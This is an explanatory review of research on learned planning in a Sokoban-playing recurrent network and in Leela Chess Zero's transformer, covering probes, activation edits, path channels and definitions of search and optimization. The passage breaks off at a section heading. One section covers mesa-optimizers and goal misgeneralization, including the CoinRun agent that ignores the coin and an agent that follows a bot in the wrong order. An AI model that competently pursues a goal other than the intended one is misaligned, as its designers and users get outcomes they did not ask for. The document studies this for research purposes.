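# Internal planning and brittle behavior in trained Sokoban and chess networks

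## The Sokoban network, the chess network and the tools used to study them

Some neural networks that learn to play a game also learn to represent future moves internally and use them to choose the next move, although nobody programmed them to plan. Researchers have studied this most closely in a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and in the network inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), one of the strongest chess engines. In both networks, researchers found information about later moves and showed that altering it changed the network's choice of its next move.

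Both networks also make mistakes that seem too simple for a system that plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted the network's box pushes from its internal state up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Yet in one simple level, the same network tries endlessly to put two boxes onto a single target. In chess, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found positions where Leela's intermediate layers favor an immediate checkmate but the final output is a different move. A network can therefore plan, in some sense, and still miss what a beginner would see. Both cases raise the question of how this happens and how far internal planning then helps a system reach its goal.

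### Sokoban and its levels

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The level ends when every box is on a target.

The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some moves cannot be undone. Suppose a box is against the top wall of a room, one square to the right of the top left corner, and its target is farther right along the same wall. If the player stands to the right of the box and steps left, the box moves into the corner. To push it out, the player would have to stand to its left or above it, and both squares are walls. The level is now unsolvable, but the game continues.

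Other traps are harder to see. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network first moves one box a square to the right. When it then tries to push a second box to its target, it blocks a third box from reaching its own. Pushing the second box to its target first would have left room for the other two. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues note in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

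The network learns from a score. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step, so solving a four-box level in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the network's design, gives a smaller step penalty of −0.01. The penalty discourages wasted moves, so it is odd that the trained network sometimes paces in circles before touching a box.

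The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by computer. Each level is a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The collection has three grades of difficulty:

- The unfiltered levels come straight from the generator. There are 900,000 for training.
- The medium levels are ones that a small trained network, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts.
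- The hard levels, 3,332 in the original count, are ones that a larger network failed to solve in ten attempts after training on the two easier grades.

"Hard" therefore means hard for networks of this family, and a person might rank the levels differently. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network only on unfiltered levels, so most of the medium and hard puzzles used to test it are more difficult than those it trained on.

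### The network that plays Sokoban

The Sokoban network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Guez and colleagues designed it to find out whether planning could arise without any machinery built for the purpose. Several earlier agents had parts shaped like a search tree, or a component that simulated the game. The DRC has only standard parts. The studies of its internal workings mostly use a copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained and released, with 1.29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (The 2019 paper printed a count of about two million. Taufeeque and colleagues asked its authors, and report that some of the printed counts were typographical errors.)

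The network receives the level as a tiny picture with one colored pixel per square. Two convolutional layers turn this picture into 32 numbers for each square. A convolutional layer applies the same small calculation at every square, using only that square and its near neighbors. The next three layers are ConvLSTM layers, which combine convolution with memory. Learned gates in each layer control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to write and how much to pass on.

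The memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores a 10×10 grid for each of 32 channels, so each channel has a value at every square. This makes it easier for researchers to study how the values stored at a square relate to that square.

The full name of the main version, DRC(3,3), refers to three layers, each run three times per move. One pass through the layers is a tick. If *s* stands for the memory of all three layers, *i* for the encoded picture and *f* for one tick, then the memory after move *t* is

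s(t) = f( f( f( s(t−1), i(t) ), i(t) ), i(t) ).

The network runs its three layers once per tick for three ticks, so each move gets nine layers of sequential computation. The term s(t−1) is the memory from the previous move, which lets the network continue a computation where it left off. An ordinary small network then converts the last layer's output into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

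A 3×3 convolution moves information only one square at a time, which is slow on a 10×10 board. To spread information faster, Guez and colleagues had the network take the average and the maximum of every channel over the whole board at each tick and feed a combination of them back to all squares at the next tick. They also fed the last layer's output back to the first. Neither addition is a planning device, and the network still learned to play well in their tests without them.

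Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning, which means that it got no description of the rules and no simulator in which to try out moves. The network played and received rewards, and the training procedure adjusted its weights so that moves followed by more reward than the network had estimated became more likely. Training ran for about two billion steps, with 256 games in parallel. Future reward was discounted by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward 30 steps away counted for about 40% of its full value, which was still enough for rewards at the end of a level to influence what the network learned.

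The trained network plays well, solving 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium validation levels. Guez and colleagues had earlier compared their own DRC(3,3) with agents that have planning structure built in. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, an agent that plays out imagined futures solved 84%, and one with a tree-shaped network solved 57%. With enough training, a network made of standard parts did better than designs that imitate a planner, which made people want to examine how it works internally.

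For comparison, both groups also trained a ResNet, a common kind of deep convolutional network. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has nine blocks of layers and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC. It has no memory between moves, so it must analyze each position from scratch in a single pass. It solves 97.9% of the unfiltered test levels, close to the DRC's rate, but only 59.4% of the medium ones. Memory is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two networks on medium levels, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because they also differ in other ways.

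### The network that plays chess

Leela is an open-source engine built on the principles of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network is much larger than the DRC. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, while Sandmann and colleagues, who studied the same model, report about 95 million.

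Leela, the chess network, is a transformer with 15 layers. Modern language models are also transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate list of numbers for each. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. It keeps 768 numbers for each square, and every layer updates them. Information moves between squares through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information flows from one square to the other.

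Monroe and Chalmers (2024) argue in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that transformers suit chess better than convolutional networks do, because any square can attend to any other within a single layer. A convolutional layer combines information from only a small neighborhood around each square, while a bishop in one corner can threaten a piece in the opposite corner.

The network ends in two output parts, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move. It scores each move using only the final numbers on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Like the ResNet, Leela keeps no internal state from one move to the next, but the original network takes the seven preceding positions as part of its input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work from the current position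 alone, so they could make small edits to positions without inventing a history for each one. Cruz (2025) also used the retrained version in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly kept the original.

The biggest difference from the Sokoban network lies in the training. Leela normally works together with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that explores lines of play and calls the network again and again. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, each round starts from the current position and follows moves down a growing tree. At every position *s* on the way, the program takes the move *a* with the highest value of

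Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves at s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average result so far after a move, P is the probability the policy head gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The formula favors moves that have turned out well and moves that have a high P but that the search has hardly tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The program passes the result back up the path and averages it into Q for each move, switching the sign at every turn because a good result for one player is bad for the other. In a real game, the engine plays the move with the most visits when the search stops.

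The policy head is also trained to match those visit counts. If the search spent 600 of its 800 visits on one move, the training target gives that move 75%. The value head learns to predict who won the game. According to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied learned from searches run by an earlier model.

The policy network was therefore trained to predict, from one pass over a position, what a long search would conclude. Looking ahead internally would help with this, but so would a very large stock of rules of thumb about good moves, and strong play alone doesn't show which the network uses. When the tree search is running, any foresight in the engine's moves might also come from the search program, so Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network by itself, one pass per position. The network still plays well this way. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela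 policy network without search reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best humans.

### Reading and changing what happens inside

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a position. They differ from one position to the next, while the weights stay fixed after training. Most of the tools below work on activations.

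A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the DRC's activations at one square, whether a box will later leave that square and in which direction. It reached an F1 score of 86.4%, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the network's solution. As another safeguard, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights. When Jenner and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts where Leela's side will move two turns ahead, accuracy was 15%, compared with 92% on the trained network.

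Even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information, which may be readable from the activations because it is a by-product of some other computation. A bulb's temperature shows whether a lamp is on, but warming the bulb will not turn the lamp on. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the DRC that predicted which box the network would push next with an F1 score of 74.2%. When they edited the activations to make the probe point to a different box, the network's behavior changed accordingly in only 5.5% of cases.

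That edit is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether behavior follows. For a probe that reads activations *h* along a direction *p*, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that lifts the reading *h·p* to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

For the box-direction probe, an edit might change the reading at some square from "right" to "up", and the test is whether the network then pushes the box up. The network followed the edit in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. A successful edit is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads, but a failed one is harder to interpret because it changes only one square, and the rest of the memory may still hold the old plan and conflict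 with the edit.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers remove part of the network, or the information in it, and measure how much performance drops. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the DRC's 96 memory channels into 59 that seemed to hold planned movements, which they named path channels, and 37 that did not. They then set one group's stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current picture, so that only the information carried over from earlier was lost. Zeroing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other group. Because this difference might have come simply from zeroing more channels, they repeated the test with 37 path channels chosen at random, and the drop was still 41.3%.

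Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with ones from a different position. Jenner and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. They make a small change elsewhere on the board that spoils this tactic, run Leela on the altered position and save its activations. Then they run Leela on the original puzzle, but overwrite the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones. If the network's preference for the knight move collapses, the activations at that square held information the choice depended on. In the middle layers, patching h4 has this effect, although the rook does not arrive there until two moves later.

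The result depends heavily on the change to the board. A drastic change would disturb activations everywhere, so it would not isolate look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated many small edits, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that made Leela stop favoring its original best move but barely affected a much weaker chess network. The weaker network served as a stand-in for simple pattern recognition, so an edit that barely affected it was more likely to matter because of its consequences several moves later.

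## What counts as a plan, look-ahead, search and robust pursuit of an outcome

In everyday speech, planning, looking ahead and searching mean much the same thing. Researchers who study the Sokoban and chess networks need narrower meanings, because a network can do one of these without the others. They also need a separate way to describe how reliably a system reaches its goal, whatever computation it uses.

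### Plans and planning

Guez and colleagues had said that the DRC plans, but not exactly what they meant. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore began with definitions. A plan, for them, is a sequence of future actions. This alone asks very little, since a wind-up toy also has a sequence of future actions ahead of it. Their experiments rest on a stricter notion, the causally represented plan. Let z(t) be the network's internal state now, s(k) the state of the game at a later step *k*, a(k) the action the network takes then, and *m* a simple model such as a linear probe. The plan is causally represented if it meets two conditions:

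- **Prediction.** The model can read later actions from the present internal state, so that a(k) ≈ m(z(t), s(k)) on average.
- **Causality.** Changing z(t) changes the later actions in the way the model predicts.

The model is given the later game state s(k) because the box-direction probe gives only a direction for each square, which determines the next push only if the box's location is also known. The second condition rules out information that a probe can read but the network does not use.

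A causally represented plan can still be a bad one, because the definition doesn't require the network to have checked where the plan leads. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) add that requirement in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them "by predicting their consequences", and lets them influence its actions. This definition is similar to the ones used in neuroscience and in classical AI, where planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal.

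Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way. The usual definition in reinforcement learning is narrower and requires an explicit world model, a component that predicts the state that follows an action. That definition would have ruled out the DRC from the start.

Evaluation is the hardest of their three conditions to test. They accept signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans. In one level, their probe first shows an obvious route for a box, and a few ticks later a longer route that avoids an obstacle on the first. The network may have noticed the obstacle, or its early activations may only represent the plan roughly. They therefore treat such examples as qualitative evidence and rely on interventions for the claim that plans affect behavior.

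### Look-ahead and search

Look-ahead means using internal information about later moves to choose the current one. Considering a single line of play is enough. In the knight puzzle described earlier, a chess player who moves the knight because that move leads to mate has looked ahead.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one "with the highest value". The plans may be incomplete and the evaluation rough, but the system has to represent competing plans and select among them. The chess player searches if they also follow a queen move for a few turns, see that it wins only a pawn, and prefer the knight move for that reason.

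Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction when they list the limits of their work on Leela. They studied look-ahead along one line and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is "what one might call *search*". Their puzzles were badly suited to that test. Each has a single winning move, and they kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because when it fails, nobody knows which line to look for inside it. Lines that a network considers and rejects are hard to find for the same reason. They also do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, since even people judge many positions without calculating.

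Planning, as Bush and colleagues define it, requires more than a causally represented plan but less than search. For example, a network might form a single plan, detect that it runs into a wall, and repair it. This counts as planning because the network evaluated its plan and acted on the result, but it isn't search because the network never had two candidate plans to compare. Researchers who agree that the DRC plans can therefore still disagree about whether it searches.

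### Optimizers and optimizing systems

Two further definitions bring in goals, one by looking inside the system and the other by looking at what happens in the world.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for outputs, plans or strategies that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The training procedure for a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that improve a score. If the trained network also searches in this way when it chooses its actions, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, and nobody sets it directly.

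On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called this definition of optimization "very mechanistic". Two systems can behave identically and still differ under it. A table listing a good move for every Sokoban position would play exactly like the search program that produced it, but only the program would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person optimized its design, though the cap itself optimizes nothing.

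"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective, which a system's internal search optimizes for, from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioral objective, but it is just to do whatever the brick does, so it isn't useful to know. The paper predicts that a system that searches will have a more coherent behavioral objective and will keep pursuing it in unfamiliar situations. However, a footnote calls this an assumption and says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

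Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by outcomes. An optimizing system has "a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations", the target set. It does so from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and "despite perturbations". The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on. Builders, materials and a building site together make an optimizing system, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap doesn't meet the definition either, because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

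Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree that depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on the research wiki of the group Dovetail, researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of an optimizing system.

### Four test cases

The two approaches give different answers about quite simple systems.

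| System | Causally represented plan | Search | Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Optimizing system (Flint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling into a valley | No | No | No | Yes, weakly |
| Thermostat, heater and room | No | No | No | Yes, within the heater's limits |
| Perfect solver with no control over the moves | No | Yes, inside the solver | Yes, on a literal reading | No |
| Perfect solver for small boards only | Yes, on small boards | Yes, on small boards | Yes | On small boards only |

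In Flint's example, a ball in a valley reaches the bottom from any starting point, even if someone pushes it on the way, but a barrier stops it. Adding a robot whose task is to bring the ball down makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also adds weaknesses, since one wrong bit in its memory might disable it.

A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, unless the night is too cold for the heater. It compares one reading with one setting and considers no alternatives, so it does not search. Unlike the ball, it can pursue a new target after a change as small as turning the dial. Flint calls this retargetability.

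Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* gives a harder case of the same kind. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formula. If so, it has no goal in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, because it never searches, and anyone trying to identify dangerous systems by looking for search would miss it. A chess program, by contrast, steers a game toward a win by searching explicitly through possible moves.

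The third case is a hypothetical program that finds the shortest solution to any Sokoban level, attached to a player that moves at random. The program searches and has an explicit objective, so it fits the wording of Hubinger and colleagues, although their argument assumes that the search selects the system's outputs. A probe could read the solution from the program's memory. But the solution would not predict the player's moves, and editing it would not change them, so it fails both conditions for a causally represented plan. It also fails the third condition of Bush and colleagues. Leela sometimes partly resembles this case, when its intermediate layers favor a checkmate but its final output is another move.

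The fourth program solves every board up to 10×10 and stops without a solution on larger ones. It searches on small boards whether or not it is ever given a large one, so it is still an optimizer. Whether it is part of an optimizing system depends on which boards count as starting points. Board size also matters for the real network, the DRC, which was trained only on 10×10 boards. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend its planned paths by 1.4, which made longer paths stable.

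The definitions disagree because search happens inside a system, while the outcome also depends on whether the search controls the actions, how accurate its predictions are and what the surroundings do. In the valley, gravity alone produces the outcome. A Sokoban board does not solve itself, so reliable success has to come from the player, though not necessarily from search.

### Measuring robust pursuit

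To turn Flint's idea into a measurement, one has to state the goal, a time limit, the starting states and the disturbances. For a family of starting states *F* and a family of disturbances *D*, the success rate is

R(F, D) = runs that reach the goal within the time limit / all runs,

where each run starts from a state in *F* and meets a disturbance from *D*. One of the families of disturbances should be "none". Together, the rates for all the combinations form a profile of the system.

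One of Flint's own examples illustrates why a profile is better than a single average. A short program finds the square root of two by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

The program moves from a guess of 1 to 1.004 on the first step, and later steps bring it to about 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 1.8 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down. The basin of attraction does not include every number the computer can store, although Flint takes it to. The program goes to −1.414 if it starts from −1, and it stops at once if it starts from 0, because the correction is zero. If it starts from 100, the guess diverges because each step overshoots by more than the last.

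A test with starting guesses between 1 and 2 would therefore show 100% success. A test with guesses spread evenly from −10 to 10 would show about 50%, because the program always succeeds for the positive guesses in that range and always fails for the negative ones. The 50% figure alone would suggest that the program is unreliable even for positive guesses.

The same thing can happen in Sokoban. The DRC that Bush and colleagues trained solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the unfiltered test set. This figure does not show whether the failures are scattered or share a pattern. If a certain arrangement of boxes defeats the network every time but rarely occurs in generated levels, it will barely lower the average. To find out, someone has to build a set of levels with that arrangement and report the solve rate on them separately. The test also needs enough runs, because an agent that fails one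 time in ten still has about a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs.

Disturbances need to be chosen with similar care. A tester might move the player to another free square, replace an occasional move with a random one, or shift a box. If the shifted box ends up stuck in a corner, no player can recover, so the test should leave out such cases or count them separately. It also helps to compare the results with a baseline, such as the success rate of a player that moves at random. Without a baseline, even the bottle cap would get a perfect score, because the water stays where it already was.

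Researchers can also disturb the network itself. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the DRC's activations to force a worse plan on it. When they stopped, the network in most cases formed a better plan and followed it, much as the square-root program recovers from an overwritten guess. This kind of recovery should have its own entry in the profile, because a system that recovers from changes to its surroundings may not recover from changes to its own workings, as with Flint's robot.

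### Incompetence and the wrong goal

A low success rate can mean that the system cannot reach the goal or that it is pursuing a different one. In *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik (2019) writes that a trained system in a new situation may break, or may competently achieve "an objective that is different from the base objective", the one used in training. Mikulik therefore proposes measuring robustness separately for capabilities and goals, but says it is not yet obvious how to measure either.

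The distinction matters because better planning helps only if the system's goal is right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the part of a system that judges outcomes is biased, better predictions can make the system plan more competently toward the wrong result.

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability,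 and one that missed the coin but reached the end as goal misgeneralization. As a baseline, they measured how often an agent that could not see the coin hit it by accident. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the game. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward *R*, and the other is that it was following some mechanical rule *d*:

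p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over rules.

Here η is the weight given to each reward or rule before the path is observed. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first quantity is, on average, larger than the second, meaning that its behavior looks directed at a goal other than the intended one.

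Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally count it as capable if a little further tuning would make it perform well. They show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoided the obstacles, followed the new bot, and kept losing reward.

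One objection is that any incompetent behavior can be redescribed as competent pursuit of some strange goal, so that an agent stuck in a corner "wants" to be there. A commenter on Mikulik's note discusses robots that plan by search but take bad routes in new settings because their search is too weak to find good ones. An observer who assumed that such a robot plans perfectly would conclude that it prefers the bad route. The commenter answers that, besides observing the system's behavior, researchers can experiment on it, for instance by fine-tuning it.

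*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes another check, which compares an agent's performance in two kinds of levels. In the first kind, the intended goal and a suspected rival goal lead to the same behavior, and in the second they lead to different behavior. If the agent does well in the first kind but, in the second, does poorly on the intended goal and well on the rival, a wrong goal is a better explanation than incompetence. In one game, agents earn reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Levels of the second kind have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys there is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

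A success-rate profile can include the same check by also scoring each family on a rival goal. Suppose a Sokoban agent keeps pushing the nearest box onto a target, which blocks the others. It may have learned to fill one target as soon as possible, or it may have failed to foresee the blockage. If it solves those levels when given more computation, with no change to its weights, the second explanation is more likely.

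## How the Sokoban network represents and builds a plan

Two overlapping research teams found the DRC's plan by training probes on separate copies of the network. One team then traced the plan to particular memory channels and used the weights to work out how the network builds it. Whether this amounts to search is still disputed, and the researchers' own answer has changed.

### Reading the plan square by square

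Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as Taufeeque and colleagues used. Its input also differs slightly, covering only the 8×8 area inside the outer walls and encoding each square as a symbol instead of a color. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so Bush and colleagues guessed that it might hold a plan square by square. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

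The correct values depend on what the network does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 levels to the end and labeled the squares afterward. Their probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores at a square, computes a weighted sum for each of the five values and picks the value with the highest sum. The probe has 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself.

Accuracy would be a misleading score here, because most squares never see another box. If 60 of the 64 squares have the label "never", a probe that always answers "never" is right 94% of the time. The F1 score avoids this problem. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are correct, recall is the share of the true cases that it finds, and

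F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The lazy probe gets an F1 score of 97% for "never" but 0 for each direction, so its average over the five labels is 19%.

On this average, the probes scored far higher than baseline probes that saw only the board. When Bush and colleagues let a probe read a 3×3 patch of memory instead of a single square, its score barely rose, although the baseline improved considerably with a larger patch of the board. The network therefore stores its plan for each square at that square. The scores also varied little between the three layers, so the researchers suspected that each layer refines the same plan.

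The probe's readings, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. The paths grow over the first few ticks and steps of a level, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in several places at once. They appear even when the researchers remove the player from the board. Bush and colleagues compared this growth to bidirectional search, which searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. They based the comparison on individual examples, so confirming it required examining the network's weights.

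The box-direction probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, described earlier, reads much the same information from their longer-trained network.

### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues next tried to replace the network's plan with a worse one. To make the network represent value *k* at a square, they added the probe's weights for that value, w(k), to the numbers *g* that the network stores there:

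g′ = g + w(k).

The researchers built two kinds of levels by hand. In one, the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, three boxes start next to targets, and the player can push the fourth along a short or a long route. They made 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. The network normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, the researchers wrote "never" into its representation of the short route at every step. They also wrote a direction into its representation of the start of the long route until the player or box had moved off in that direction. They counted a success only when the network solved the level by the long route.

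| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes test whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. Edits with random probes sometimes worked, perhaps because a large enough disturbance on the short path spoils it. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Edits with the trained probes still worked much more often in every layer, and when they worked, the probe usually showed a new, connected plan along the long path.

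Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper tested edits that changed a single planned push to each of the three alternative directions. These edits succeeded far more often in the best case, where success in any of the three directions counts, than on average. The gap arises because some of the alternatives are bad moves. Suppose the network plans to push a box right, and pushing it up or left would trap it in a corner, so "down" is the only sensible alternative. A network that follows only that edit scores 33% on average at this square and 100% in the best case. The average understates how far the plan controls behavior, because avoiding a ruinous push counts as a failure. Since the best case gives the researchers three attempts, it overstates the plan's control.

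In the same paper, edits based on a probe for the player's own moves had little effect, whereas Bush and colleagues reached 98.8% for the player's path. The later study of the weights found that the network copies much of the player's route from the planned box pushes, which helps explain the difference. If researchers change one step of the route, the planned pushes remain and can restore the old step at the next tick. Bush and colleagues blocked the whole short path at every step, in levels they had built so that the player could walk to the boxes by two routes and the planned pushes did not determine which one it took.

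### The channels that hold the plan

Probes combine many channels, so they don't show which ones carry the plan. In their paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues examined individual channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. Other channels represent pushes in the other directions and the player's own moves.

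Of the 96 channels, 20 track box pushes, 18 track the player's moves and 29 mix several directions. Another eight mainly mark targets and other objects, and the remaining 21 have no clear meaning. Eight of the player channels only relay the next move. The other 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels.

The researchers checked the labels by trying to predict each channel's values from the current board and the network's future moves. Many channels store their map of the board shifted by a square or two, so the researchers first had to correct for the shift. The predictions had an average correlation with the real values of 66.4% for the box channels and 50.8% for the player channels. When the predictions used only the current board, the correlations stayed below 20%.

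Each convolution moves information by only one square, so having channels for the same direction in different layers lets a path grow by several squares within one move. Having several channels also lets the network cover different periods, with short-term channels predicting moves up to about 10 steps ahead and long-term channels predicting moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead.

The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when a plan uses the same square twice. For example, a plan might push a box right from a square and later push a box down from the same square. The short-term "right" channel holds the first push and suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square, while a long-term "down" channel holds the later push. After the first push, the short-term "right" signal disappears, the suppression ends, and the later push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

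The earlier memory experiment, which zeroed the values carried over from previous moves, supports the division into path channels and others. Its drops in solve rate are proportional reductions, not percentage points. In another ablation in the same paper, a 100% drop means that the network solved nothing, and a network that starts below 100% cannot drop by 100 points. The network would therefore still solve about 32% of medium levels without the memory in the 59 path channels, 69% without the memory in the other 37 channels, and 45% without the memory in 37 randomly chosen path channels.

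### How a path grows

At each tick, every channel computes a new value at every square. Simplified, the calculation is

c(new) = k · c(old) + w · n

h = o · tanh(c(new)).

Here *c* is a layer's internal store and *h* is what it passes on, including the path channels. The gates *k*, *w* and *o* control how much the layer keeps, writes and outputs, and *n* is the new content. Taufeeque and colleagues tested which parts matter by replacing them with their average values. Replacing *c*(old) at the start of each move reduced the solve rate by 21.3%, while replacing *k* reduced it by only 2.7%. Replacing *w*, *n*, *o* or *h* left the network unable to solve any level.

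The plan therefore survives from tick to tick mainly because *h* feeds into the next calculation. The new content at row *r* and column *q* is

n(r, q) = tanh( Σ K(a, b) · h(r+a, q+b) + picture + constant ),

where the sum covers all relevant channels, and *a* and *b* each take the values −1, 0 and 1. *K* is a kernel, a 3×3 grid of weights that determines how a channel's values on and around a square affect another channel, or the same one, at that square. The gates *w* and *o* use similar sums. The kernels are the same at every square, so whatever they do in one part of the board they also do elsewhere.

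The network starts its paths from the input image. The two layers that encode the image are linear, so the researchers could merge them with the layers that follow and see directly how a colored pixel affects each path channel. A box activates the "box right" channel on squares to its right, in effect starting a plan to push it right. A target activates the same channel on squares to its left, because a box pushed right from there would move toward the target. The other directions work the same way.

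Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend these fragments. If "box right" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would arrive. A backward kernel activates it on the square to the left, from which a box could have come. Other kernels add turns. A box pushed right from row 2, column 3 arrives at row 2, column 4, where the player might push it down, so a turn kernel activates "box down" there.

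The straight kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path tends to continue straight and turns only when something stops it. Targets, walls and the squares next to boxes send negative signals into the path channels, which keep paths from running past a target or into an obstacle.

These kernels encode part of the rules of Sokoban, namely where a box ends up after a push. The network had to learn this from rewards. The researchers call the kernels part of a transition model, which predicts how each action changes the situation. A complete model would also have to track where every box stands after each push and whether the player can still get behind the next box.

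### Erasing dead ends

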